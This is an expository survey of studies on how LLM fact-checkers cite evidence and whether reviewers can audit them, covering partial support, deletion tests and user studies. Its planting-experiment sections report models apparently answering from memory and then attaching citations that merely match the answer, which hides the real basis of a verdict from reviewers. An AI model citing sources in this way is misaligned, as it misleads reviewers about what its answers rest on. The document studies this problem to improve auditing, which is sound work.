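Researchers say a quotation partially supports a claim when it backs some of the claim's points and not others, but they disagree about whether this still applies when the source contradicts the other points. Zhang and colleagues still count the support as partial, while *Verifiable by Construction* labels a claim contradicted if the quotation conflicts with any of its points. Suppose a summary states that 12 percent of patients had nausea and none vomited, and the source confirms the 12 percent but reports three cases of vomiting. The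 statement is partially supported under the first definition and contradicted under the second, so rates of partial support from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Verbatim quotations for clinical claims

*Verifiable by Construction*, a September 2026 study from Johns Hopkins University, measured how often genuine quotations fully support the claims they accompany. A language model wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of four clinical guidelines on cardiovascular disease and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question and had to answer in two or three sentences, attaching a short verbatim quotation to each claim.

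After a program had discarded quotations that didn't match the source, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged each claim against the quotations that remained. It saw the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the rest of the guideline. A claim counted as fully supported only if the quotations backed every point in it. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Of those, fully supported | Of those, at least partly supported |
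|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 99.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 83.1% |

Almost every quotation was relevant to its claim. Across all 14 models, the judge found full support for 55 percent of the 7,049 quoted claims, partial support for 43 percent and no support for 118 claims. It found two contradictions. A reviewer who just glances at a quotation to check that it is relevant will nearly always be satisfied, and will not notice when the support is only partial.

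The judge also recorded how each claim went beyond its quotation. In 87 percent of the 3,145 cases, the claim included a point that wasn't in the quotation. In 9 percent, the claim was stronger than the quoted statement, for instance with "should" in place of "is reasonable", and in 4 percent it covered a wider group of patients. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

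The missing support was usually in the text the models had received. For claims that added a point to what their quotations supported, the researchers gave the judging model the full guideline sections and asked it to copy out the missing evidence. It found a passage for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 such claims. Counting these, the sections supported 85.1 percent of all Opus 5's claims, while the quotations Opus 5 had chosen fully supported 37.1 percent. A string match confirmed that the recovered passages were in the sections, but the judging model also decided whether they were sufficient, so 85.1 percent may be too high. Still, a reviewer who rejected every claim that its quotation only partly supported would reject many that the guideline supports.

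Some of the shortfall came from the instructions, which asked for a short quotation. When the researchers asked for one that supports every point of the claim, the quotations became 27 percent longer and the share of claims they fully supported rose by 11 percentage points on average. Long claims were fully supported less often than short ones, but length doesn't account for all of the difference between models. The quotations fully supported 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims of fewer than 25 words and 59 percent of Claude Opus 5's.

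The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claim and quotation. They confirmed all 30 that the judge had rated fully supported, but also found full support in four or five of the 30 it had rated partly supported. Grok 4.3, used as an alternative judge, was stricter and rated 66 percent of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims and 30 percent of Claude Opus 5's as fully supported.

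A quotation can also count as full support in this study without being sufficient evidence. The judge would have passed a quotation whose heading limits the advice to pregnant patients, because it wasn't shown the heading. The study therefore measures only the shortfalls that are visible in the quotation.

### The "365 animals" case

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that lies outside the quotation. Its checker is more elaborate than the one with four program rules. Two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program confirms that the quotations appear in the supplied passages. A third call, the auditor, then judges each quotation without being told whether it was proposed for or against the claim. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor agrees with the proposer, and the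 checker abstains if no quotation survives. It never certifies "not enough information", which makes sense because no quotation could prove that verdict.

The researchers ran this checker on 300 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset in which annotators recorded evidence as questions and answers. In one condition, they replaced each claim's evidence with items written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Its eight unrelated items included a question about where "this statement", meaning a different claim, had appeared, with the answer "A prank website called React 365". Both proposers quoted this as refuting the vegan claim. The auditor accepted the quotation as a refutation, and the program returned "refuted", the equivalent of contradicted.

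The quotation was genuine and had passed an independent reading. But "this statement" referred to an unrelated news story that shared only the number 365 with the claim. The inference would have been poor even if the item had been about the right claim, since a statement can appear on a prank website and still be true. The checker's input did not record which statement the question was about. If the display had identified the statement, a reviewer could have rejected the verdict immediately.

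With a 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the checker reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims in this condition. A 27-billion-parameter auditor reduced the number of verdicts to 25 and rejected the React 365 quotation. Of the original 38 verdicts, 28 matched the dataset's label. Some of the supposedly unrelated items were probably relevant to the claims, because the researchers had chosen items with similar wording, and the model may have already known other answers. A matching label therefore doesn't show that the quoted passage justified the verdict.

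### A legal rule with an exception

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on evaluating legal answers, gives an example where the source is on the right subject but doesn't apply to the person asking. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The answer says yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when one side is the federal government or one of its agencies. A litigant who believed the answer on day 40 might not appeal, even though they had 20 days left.

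The cited rule supports the statement that civil appeals are ordinarily due within 30 days, but not the advice that this person has 30 days. The same quotation would have supported that advice if the opponent had been a private company, so a reviewer needs to know both the facts of the case and the exception. A checker that had the facts and the whole rule should return "contradicted" and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(B), but if it stops at the first matching provision, it returns "supported" with a real and relevant quotation.

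Taranukhin and Shwartz propose separate labels for a source that supports only a narrower statement, one that is silent on the point, and one that doesn't apply because of its date, jurisdiction or legal status. They tried the labels on 42 pairs of claim and authority from 18 answers they wrote themselves. The test shows how the labels work, but it doesn't measure how often real systems make such mistakes.

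### How strictly to read a passage

A checker could avoid some of these errors by requiring the passage to state everything in the claim, but it would also reject good evidence. In another of Pavlíček and colleagues' cases, the claim named two men jailed for eight months after throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but called the men only "the pair". A single 9-billion-parameter model, given the passages and asked for a verdict, returned "supported", which matched the dataset's label. The 27-billion-parameter model returned "not enough information" because the names were missing.

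The larger model judged claims strictly throughout the experiment. When it labelled a claim supported or refuted, it was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the smaller model. But it recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the smaller model recognised 72. Its instructions required evidence for the whole claim, so it arguably followed them more closely than the annotators had followed their own standard.

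Program rules can be too strict as well. One claim put tourism at 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, while three pieces of evidence put it at 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent. The proposers and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim, but a rule blocked the verdict because the claim had no stated period. The rule is meant to prevent a real mistake, comparing figures from different years, but here all three figures were less than half the claimed one.

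The definition of sufficient evidence refers to a careful reader, and these cases show that it also depends on what that reader may assume. Most people would accept that "the pair" in a matching news story are the men in the claim, but fewer should accept that a general deadline applies to a particular lawsuit. Whoever sets up a checker has to decide which assumptions it may make. A reviewer who doesn't know that policy can't tell whether "unsupported" means that the passage lacks evidence or only that it leaves out a name.

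### An audit of "unsupported" labels

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) audited labels from VeriScore, a tool that extracts claims from a model's answer and compares each one with ten web search results. Their paper, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reports on a sample of 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had labelled supported and half unsupported. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, using only the evidence provided and without seeing VeriScore's labels. The analysis counted "cannot tell" as unsupported.

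The annotators agreed with each other on 203 claims. Among these, they confirmed 97 percent of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65 percent of its "unsupported" labels. One would expect this gap, because the tool needs only one passage that establishes a claim to accept it, while a rejection is wrong if the tool overlooks such a passage anywhere in the ten search results.

The asymmetry did not appear when the evidence came from Wikipedia. The researchers also had the same verifier judge each biography claim against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. The annotators agreed on 142 of these judgments, and confirmed 76 percent of the "supported" labels and 78 percent of the "unsupported" ones.

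Much of the change can be explained by how many claims had support. The published percentages imply the approximate counts below.

| Evidence | Claims on which annotators agreed | Supported, according to annotators | Supported claims the verifier missed | Unsupported claims it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 203 | about 146 (72%) | about 28 of 146 (19%) | about 4 of 57 (7%) |
| Wikipedia | 142 | about 54 (38%) | about 22 of 54 (41%) | about 10 of 88 (11%) |

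If most claims have support, even a modest rate of misses means that many rejected claims are in fact supported, whereas most rejections are correct if few claims have support. If the verifier had made errors on the Wikipedia sample at the same rates as with web search, about 88 percent of its "supported" labels and 89 percent of its "unsupported" labels would have been correct, so the change in the mix of claims is enough to remove the asymmetry. The actual figures were lower because the verifier also made more errors with Wikipedia, possibly because it searched the articles in windows of 25 words, which can separate a statement from its context.

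In the last two columns, the verifier missed existing support more often than it accepted claims without support, whichever evidence it used. This asymmetry in its reading persisted even though the asymmetry in its labels disappeared. The numbers are small, though, and leaving out claims the annotators disagreed on probably removed some of the hardest ones. The share of "unsupported" labels that are right depends on how many of a team's claims have support, so a team that wants to know how far to trust these labels should measure that share on its own documents.

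Even a confirmed "unsupported" label shows only that the displayed evidence doesn't support the claim. Amatya and colleagues found that Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web search supported. A fact-checker that used only the Wikipedia article would label the rest "unsupported", even though web search found evidence for them. Readers may take "unsupported" to mean "false" if the display doesn't name the source.

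A checker's failure to find a usable quotation is weak evidence too. In the AVeriTeC experiment, the checker that used the 9-billion-parameter model throughout abstained on 132 claims when given the annotated evidence. The dataset labels only 34 of these as lacking enough evidence. On most of the others, the checker had proposed quotations and then rejected them.

### What to show when there is nothing to quote

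For an "unsupported" verdict, a checker can show the passages that come closest to the claim. A reviewer can then catch the error that was common in the VeriScore audit, where the search results contained support and the model missed it. But the reviewer can't tell from these passages whether the search missed better ones. *Verifiable by Construction* gives an idea of how often a search fails, because each of its questions came from a known subsection of the guidelines. A search by shared words missed that subsection for 19 percent of questions even when it returned ten, and a search by embeddings missed it for 11 percent. The best language model, choosing about four subsections from short summaries, missed it for 7 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the failures, since another subsection may sometimes have answered the question just as well. However, every question had an answer in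 the guidelines, while the sources searched for a real claim may not contain the evidence needed to check it.

The checker can also mark the exact words of the claim that lack support. In the aspirin example it would mark "from 12 weeks' gestation", and the reviewer could search the guideline for "12 weeks" instead of checking the whole sentence. The marking doesn't prove that the guideline omits the point, and in the clinical study such points usually did have support elsewhere. Marking also fails when a claim leaves out a condition, because there are no words to mark. Every word of "12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea" seems to match the high-dose passage. The checker would have to suggest adding "at the high dose" and show the heading those words come from.

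A record of the search shows the reviewer how much of the source the verdict covers. It should list the documents and their versions, the sections the model read and the search terms it used. Taranukhin and Shwartz want a similar record for legal answers, with the collection of sources, the date of the analysis and an explicit mark where no authority is available. With such a record, the nausea verdict could read "no rate for patients on the drug found in any of the report's 40 pages", which a reviewer can test more easily than "unsupported". No record of an open-web search can be complete, but for a short report the record can show that the model received every page. The reviewer then only has to check whether the model read them correctly.

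The record can include plain word searches, which a reviewer can repeat in seconds. If "nausea", "vomiting" and "sick" appear nowhere in the report, the report probably doesn't give a nausea rate. But the search can miss an unfamiliar abbreviation, a broader category such as "gastrointestinal events", or a table stored as an image. Converting images to text helps, but the search then covers only the converted text. In the clinical study, a language model transcribed the guidelines' figures and tables, so later searches would have missed any value it left out.

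## Whether the cited passage is what led the checker to its verdict

The passage a checker cites may not be what led it to its verdict. Suppose a checker accepts the claim that 12 percent of patients on a drug had nausea, and cites the table row that gives 24 of 200. The model may have calculated the rate from that row. Or it may have produced the verdict "supported" from information about the drug in its training data, and then found a row that fitted. The reviewer sees the same display in both cases. Reading the claim and the report is enough to check whether the row supports the verdict, but not whether the row caused it, because that depends on how the model reached the verdict.

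A cited passage can also cause a verdict without supporting it. If the sentence about the high-dose group led the checker to accept the claim for all patients, the citation correctly identifies the source of a mistake. Researchers often call a citation "faithful" if the model relied on it, but "causal citation" is less ambiguous because "faithful" can also describe a text that its source supports.

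### Deletion tests

One way to test for cause is to remove the span and run the checker again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label, turned this idea into two scores. Let p(v | c, D) be the probability that the checker gives verdict v to claim c when it has the source D. For a cited span s, the scores are:

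comprehensiveness = p(v | c, D) − p(v | c, D without s)

sufficiency = p(v | c, D) − p(v | c, s)

Comprehensiveness measures how much the checker's confidence in its verdict drops when the span is removed. A high score suggests that the span influenced the verdict, and a negative score means that confidence rose without it. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when the checker is given only the span, so a low score is better. The name can mislead, because a span that is enough for the model may not be sufficient evidence for a careful reader.

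The invented probabilities below are for the verdict "supported" on the nausea claim, with the table row as the cited span.

| Situation | Whole report | Report without row | Row alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the row gives the rate | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| The report's summary repeats the rate | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| The model remembers the rate | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

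In the first situation, both scores indicate that the row caused the verdict. In the second, the checker may have relied on the row just as heavily, but deleting it changes little because the summary still gives the rate. In the third, the checker hardly needs the report, yet its scores are almost the same as in the second, and its sufficiency score is the best of the three. To distinguish the second situation from the third, a tester can delete every statement of the rate or give the checker the claim with no source. Confidence should fall sharply if the checker was relying on the report and stay high if it was relying on memory.

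Deletion also produces texts unlike the model's usual input. A table row without its column headings is hard to read, and a paragraph with a sentence missing may refer to "this rate" when no rate remains. The model's confidence can fall because the text is odd, even if the deleted words didn't affect the original verdict. Retraining the model on shortened texts would make them part of its usual input, but the test would then measure the retrained model instead of the original.

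DeYoung and colleagues guarded against some of this by also scoring words chosen at random. In one of their datasets, the task is to decide whether a medical trial found that a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome. They ranked the words of each article by the model's attention weights, which are numbers the model assigns to words as it combines them. This ranking agreed with the passages people had marked far better than a random one did (0.506 against 0.014, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the highlighted words would have looked sensible to a reader. Yet removing them made no more difference than removing random words (comprehensiveness scores of −0.002 and −0.001). The classifier was weak, so the exact scores matter less than the contrast between how sensible the words looked and how little they affected the result.

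A checker can also restrict what the model reads. In one of the benchmark's designs, one model selects sentences and a second gives the verdict from those sentences alone. On FEVER, which here contained only supported and refuted claims, the pair's verdicts scored 0.877, compared with 0.870 for a model that read the full text. DeYoung and colleagues regard such citations as causal by construction, because the second model saw nothing else from the source. That argument is weaker for a large language model, which can also draw on what it learned in training. The design also doesn't show why the first model chose those sentences.

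### Planting a phrase in the wrong passage

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, added words instead of deleting them. They studied Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to answer questions from supplied passages and cite them. The questions came from real users, and the model received five Wikipedia passages with each one.

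Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then appended that name to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, added it to the other five and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited all three passages. They repeated this with phrases from other answers, using three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the phrase | Questions | Runs that repeated the phrase | Runs that cited the planted passage for it |
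|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues take this result to mean that up to 57 percent of citations are post-rationalized, meaning that the model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that fits. But the 57 percent is a share of planted passages, so it doesn't estimate how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalized. In the *Rocky* example, the model may instead have drawn its answer from the two original passages and then added a third citation because the name matched. The experiment is good evidence that the model attaches citations to matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory.

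A planted passage might also have given real support, especially if it was already about the film. To check, the researchers reran the 679 cases in which the model had cited a planted passage, giving it only that passage. The model produced the original phrase in 115 of them (17 percent), so most planted passages probably didn't contain the answer. When given all the passages it had originally cited for the phrase, it produced the phrase in 261 cases (38 percent). That is surprisingly low, perhaps because the model's wording varied from run to run or because some of the original citations had little to do with the answer. The study tested a compressed version of one model on one set of questions, many of them about well-known facts that a model could recall without any passages.

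Three later papers change the test. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the planting experiment with an added control and compares a model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines what happens inside the model as it generates a citation. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one and asks the question again. If the new answer gives only the false value, the model used the passages, and if it gives only the original value, the model relied on memory. The test excludes answers that give both values or neither.

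Editing the cited report is a good way to test a fact-checker. A tester could set the nausea row to 58 of 200, change every other mention of the rate to match, and leave the claim at 12 percent. A checker that relies on the report should switch from "supported" to "contradicted". The edited report still reads naturally and no longer contains the original rate, which avoids both problems with deletion. *Cited but Unused* has to exclude questions that contain the value, since nobody can edit the question. A checker's claim can still keep its number because the tester is watching the verdict. However, the edit creates a conflict between the report and the model's memory. A model that normally uses reports, but falls back on its memory when a figure is surprising, could look as if it never uses them.

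### The smallest passage that reproduces the answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents BLIP, a program that searches for a passage that can be shown to produce the answer, instead of testing the one the model cites. One of its intended uses is a database of police use-of-force records, where journalists extract officers' names from files dozens of pages long and need to check the results.

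BLIP treats a set of sentences as verifiable provenance if the same model, given only those sentences and the same question, returns an equivalent answer. The provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. The search has two phases:

1. BLIP divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks from the top of the ranking until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a binary search over the ranking.
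2. It then deletes sentences from the blocks that remain, singly or in batches that double in size, and restores any whose removal changes the answer. It stops when a full pass removes nothing.

On research papers of about 9,000 tokens, the recommended version of BLIP kept 3.3 percent of the text. The search took about eight seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as answering the question. Lin and colleagues also asked models to list the sentences behind their own answers. Those sentences alone reproduced the answer 65 percent of the time for GPT-4o mini, 74 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. BLIP's rate is 100 percent because it accepts only sets of sentences that reproduce the answer.

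In terms of the deletion scores, BLIP looks for a passage with good sufficiency, meaning one that could have produced the answer by itself. It does not measure comprehensiveness, because it never removes the passage from the full document to check whether the answer changes. The passage it returns is therefore not always the one the model used. For example, if a trial report gives the nausea rate in both a table and the summary, BLIP may return the summary sentence even if the model relied on the table.

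Some passages lead a model to the same answer only by coincidence. A model asked for the average of the numbers 1 to 5 may well answer 3 if it sees only the 3. A model asked for a paper's year of publication may find the right year in the reference list, attached to a different paper. BLIP can keep searching and return several distinct passages so that a person can pick one that supports the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to find every such passage. This matters most when the answer is wrong, because a reader who rejects one bad passage can't be sure that no better one exists.

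The smallest passage that reproduces an "unsupported" verdict is an empty one, because a checker with no source at all should return "unsupported". This fits the earlier point that no quotation can prove "unsupported". An empty or irrelevant passage would be more informative for a "supported" verdict, because it would suggest that the model had accepted the claim from memory.

Lin and colleagues distinguish a passage that is enough for the model from one that is enough for a person, and their user study found some passages that were enough only for the model and others that were enough only for a person. Eight people judged answers to questions about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. They saw BLIP's passage, the results of an ordinary similarity search, or no passage. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated BLIP's passages 4.75 on average for usefulness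 in supporting the answer, and the search results 3.1. They thought BLIP's passages held the right amount of information 82 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for the search results.

When participants found text unnecessary, it was usually because they already knew what the model needed from it. One passage mentioned Amazon before the sentence "we employed 29,239 people". The model needed that mention to connect the sentence with the company, but participants worked out the connection without it. In the police report, the model needed less text than participants did. A line naming the reporting officer as the "involved officer" was enough for the model to list him among those who had used force, but participants couldn't tell from that line whether he had used force.

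The police example matters more for auditing, because an accurate account of what led the model to its answer may still leave a reviewer unable to judge that answer, and the reviewer's doubt may be justified. The averages are rough because there were only eight participants. The ratings also measure how well a passage seemed to support the answer, not whether people noticed wrong answers.

### Does an audit need the cause?

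Wallat and colleagues argue that citations deserve trust only if the model used them. They point out that sources in law and medicine are complex and that simple fact-checking may not be enough. A reviewer who can't fully judge a passage may rely on the reputation of its source instead. But the reputation of a source, such as a respected guideline, supports a verdict only if the model based the verdict on that source. If the model answered from memory, the reviewer is trusting the model without realizing it.

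A checker that reaches the verdict "supported" before choosing a passage will search the report for one that matches. In a long report it may well find one, such as the 12 percent figure for the high-dose group, and leave out the 8 percent figure for all patients. The quotation is then a poor sample of what the report contains.

On the other side, whether a verdict is correct depends on the claim and the source, not on how the model reached it. If the table row gives 24 of 200 and nothing in the report qualifies it, "supported" is right even if the checker guessed. A reviewer who learned that the row played no part would have no reason to withdraw approval. Proof that the high-dose sentence caused the wrong verdict wouldn't make that verdict correct either.

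Some evidence also suggests that citations added after an answer is written can support its claims better than citations written along with it, although Wallat and colleagues regard the added citations as non-causal by design. In Saxena and colleagues' comparison, two reviewers found every claim backed by its cited evidence in 78 percent of the responses with citations added afterwards, against 69 percent of those with citations written along with the text. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards as the first choice for high-stakes uses. They did not measure whether the cited passages led to the answers, but their result is evidence against treating a citation as defective just because it was added afterwards.

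For a single verdict, the second argument is better, provided that the evidence is sufficient and the reviewer can understand it. The selection problem is real, but causal citations don't solve it. If the high-dose sentence caused the checker's error, a causal citation would show the reviewer that same sentence, and they would be no better off. Showing the heading and any passages that point the other way would help. The argument from authority is stronger because it concerns reviewers who can't judge the passage. But under the definition used here, the verdict isn't auditable for those reviewers, and knowing its cause would give them a reason to trust it, not the ability to check it.

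Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source. This makes sense for a system that answers general questions. But a fact-checker's verdict is about a particular source, so the reviewer needs the table row no matter what first led the model to its answer. The fact-checker could add a note that the answer came from memory, but only alongside the row.

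The cause of a checker's verdicts matters when someone uses them to judge how reliable the checker is. Suppose a reviewer approves fifty verdicts on trials of well-known drugs, each with a fitting quotation, and decides that the checker reads trial reports reliably. If the checker was instead recalling published results from its training, it may do much worse on a drug that appeared later. The quotations were good evidence that the fifty verdicts were correct, but poor evidence that the next one would be. Editing the figures in a few of the reports and running the checker again would have revealed the problem.

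Developers need to know what caused an error to fix it. If the high-dose sentence caused it, supplying headings with each passage may help. If the checker would have returned "supported" without that sentence, headings won't help, and the developers should look at the model's memory or instructions instead. A deletion test shows which is the case with one extra run, as long as the 12 percent figure doesn't appear elsewhere.

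Bias is harder to detect from citations. A checker might accept a company's claims more readily because the company is famous, yet cite a relevant passage each time, so a reader would see nothing wrong in any single case. A tester could replace the famous name with an unknown one in both the claim and the source, changing nothing else, and compare the verdicts over many claims. Even a causal citation, meant to show what led to the verdict, would not reveal this bias if it listed only the sentences containing evidence, since the name might appear anywhere.

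These tests take extra model runs and assess the checker as a whole, so it makes sense for developers to run them on a sample of verdicts. Developers can log the passage that led the model to its verdict and show reviewers a different one. For the police report, the log would contain the line that names the officer, and the display would add the account of what he did.

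## Whether cited passages help reviewers find errors

Reviewers have to work with the passage a fact-checker cites, even if a different passage led to its verdict. Only experiments on people can show whether cited passages help reviewers catch wrong verdicts. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2022, mostly on related tasks such as answering questions about a long story or reading an AI-written summary of a medical note.

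### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, reviewers judge the same claims and verdicts with and without the cited passages, and every reviewer can open the full source. Some of the verdicts are wrong, and the researchers report results separately for right and wrong verdicts.

If the claims differ between conditions, one set may simply be easier. If every verdict is right, a span that makes people more trusting has the same effect as one that makes them better judges. Pooling the results also hides the difference, because most of a good checker's verdicts are right. Suppose a checker is right on 90 of 100 claims, and reviewers behave as follows (the percentages are invented):

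| Display | Right verdicts approved | Wrong verdicts rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spans | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Spans that persuade | 95% | 45% | 90% |
| Spans that reveal errors | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Reviewers who see the persuasive spans make the most correct decisions overall, but they also approve more wrong verdicts than reviewers who see no spans. Someone who looked only at the last column, which gives overall correct decisions, would therefore choose the wrong display.

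A study should give reviewers the full source both with and without the cited passage. People will do better with a table row from the trial report than with nothing to read, but reviewers normally have the report, so the study should test whether adding the row saves time or prevents mistakes. Both conditions should also show the verdict, since a red or green label can change a decision by itself. None of the studies below meets all these requirements.

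### Snippets chosen by people

The first evidence comes from research on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used people in place of the AI systems. Fourteen professional writers read passages of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each wrote up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each from the passage.

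The researchers then gave the questions to 194 crowdworkers who hadn't read the stories. The workers had 90 seconds per question and saw either the full story alone, the story with the snippets for both answers, or the story with the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the story.

The researchers had chosen wrong answers that had fooled people reading in a hurry, that careful readers had picked as the most tempting, or both. They report the percentage of correct answers for each group:

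| Wrong answer | Story only | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Most tempting to careful readers | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Accuracy was lower in every row when workers also saw the arguments, though still higher than with the story alone. Workers were also faster with snippets, taking a median of 54 seconds, or 57 with snippets and arguments, compared with 69 with the story alone.

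Workers in all three conditions judged the same set of questions and could search the whole story, so the snippets probably caused the gain. No language model wrote anything the workers saw, so improvements in models haven't made the finding outdated. However, the workers chose between two answers, knowing that one was right and seeing evidence for both, rather than reviewing a verdict.

Workers chose an answer 2.8 percentage points more often for each additional snippet cited for it, or 4.2 points more often when they also saw the arguments. If the number of snippets influences people regardless of content, a checker could get a wrong verdict approved by citing more passages. In a pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, extra time helped most when people had only the story, so snippets may matter less to a reviewer who has time to search the source.

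Workers who reported reading the snippets were more accurate than those who didn't, but this may be because careful people are more likely both to read snippets and to answer correctly. Workers who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after being misled.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, then tested whether counter-arguments would help. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. All the judges had snippets, so the study can show whether adding arguments helps, but not what the snippets contribute.

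With snippets alone, the judges were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.1 percent, and they abstained on the rest. With arguments, they were right 72.8 percent of the time and wrong 20.4 percent. With counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2 and 20.7 percent. The arguments had no statistically significant effect.

The judges' pay at first rewarded abstaining when they were less than 60 percent sure. When the researchers raised this threshold to 75 percent, judges with snippets alone abstained on 23 percent of questions, up from 8 percent. They gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so their accuracy on the questions they answered rose only from 81 to 82 percent. It would have risen more if they had known which of their answers were doubtful. A reviewer with snippets may likewise have trouble telling which decisions need a second look.

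### Links from a summary to its source

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, tested passages chosen by a model. GPT-4, then a leading model, summarized medical notes, split each summary into short claims, and matched the claims to passages in the original note. Readers saw the summary and the note side by side, and moving the cursor over a claim highlighted the matching passage. In the comparison condition, they saw the same two texts without the highlighting.

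According to one summary, the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The linked line in the note described the patient's hypertension as stable, with the current treatment to continue. A reader who followed the link could see that this line mentioned no tests. Without the link, a patient would have had to know to look for the word "hypertension".

The study had 21 participants, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, and the analysis covers the 20 who finished. Each answered four questions about summaries with real GPT-4 errors, then four about summaries that physicians had verified. Participants had links for half the questions in each set, with the order balanced so that equal numbers answered each question with and without them. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no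 wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed about 3 percent of the time.

On the summaries with errors, participants answered 70 percent of questions correctly with links and 12.5 percent without. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On the verified summaries they answered 90 percent correctly with links and 75 percent without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08).

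This design meets most of the requirements. Both conditions used the same questions and gave full access to the source, and the researchers reported results for flawed and verified summaries separately. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 70 and 12.5 percent are 28 and 5 correct answers out of 40 each, on four questions the researchers designed to be tricky. Participants also knew that physicians had verified the second set of summaries, so the difference between the two sets may partly reflect how closely they read each one.

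Participants' confidence in their answers didn't differ significantly with or without links, even though those without links got 35 of 40 answers wrong when the summaries contained errors. Asking reviewers how confident they were would not have revealed the problem.

The main difference from a fact-checker is that these links carried no verdict. A link meant only that a passage was related to a claim, so the reader still had to decide whether the two agreed. When a checker shows the same passage under the word "supported", a reviewer may not judge independently whether it supports the claim.

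The study also didn't measure what happens when a link is wrong, though Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that an incorrect link could make readers overestimate how well the source supports a claim. Physicians reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct and 12 incorrect. In the other 18, the claim departed slightly from the meaning of the passage. Some of the incorrect links led to only one of two relevant sentences.

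Checking a whole summary also took longer than answering a single question. The physicians usually needed 10 to 25 minutes to verify a typical 150-word summary and its links against a 300-word note. The participants took one to three minutes to answer one question, which told them what to look for.

### Evidence with error marks and suggested edits

Krishna and colleagues presented a tool in 2024 that shows reviewers error marks and suggested edits along with the evidence. To test it on people, they screened 23 candidates and kept the four who were best at finding errors. Each had three minutes to check a summary against a news article.

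GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the summaries. They contained few errors, so the researchers used the same model to insert subtle ones. The checker was a version of Flan-UL2, an openly available model from Google. Both models are now several generations old, so the results don't show how much a current checker would help.

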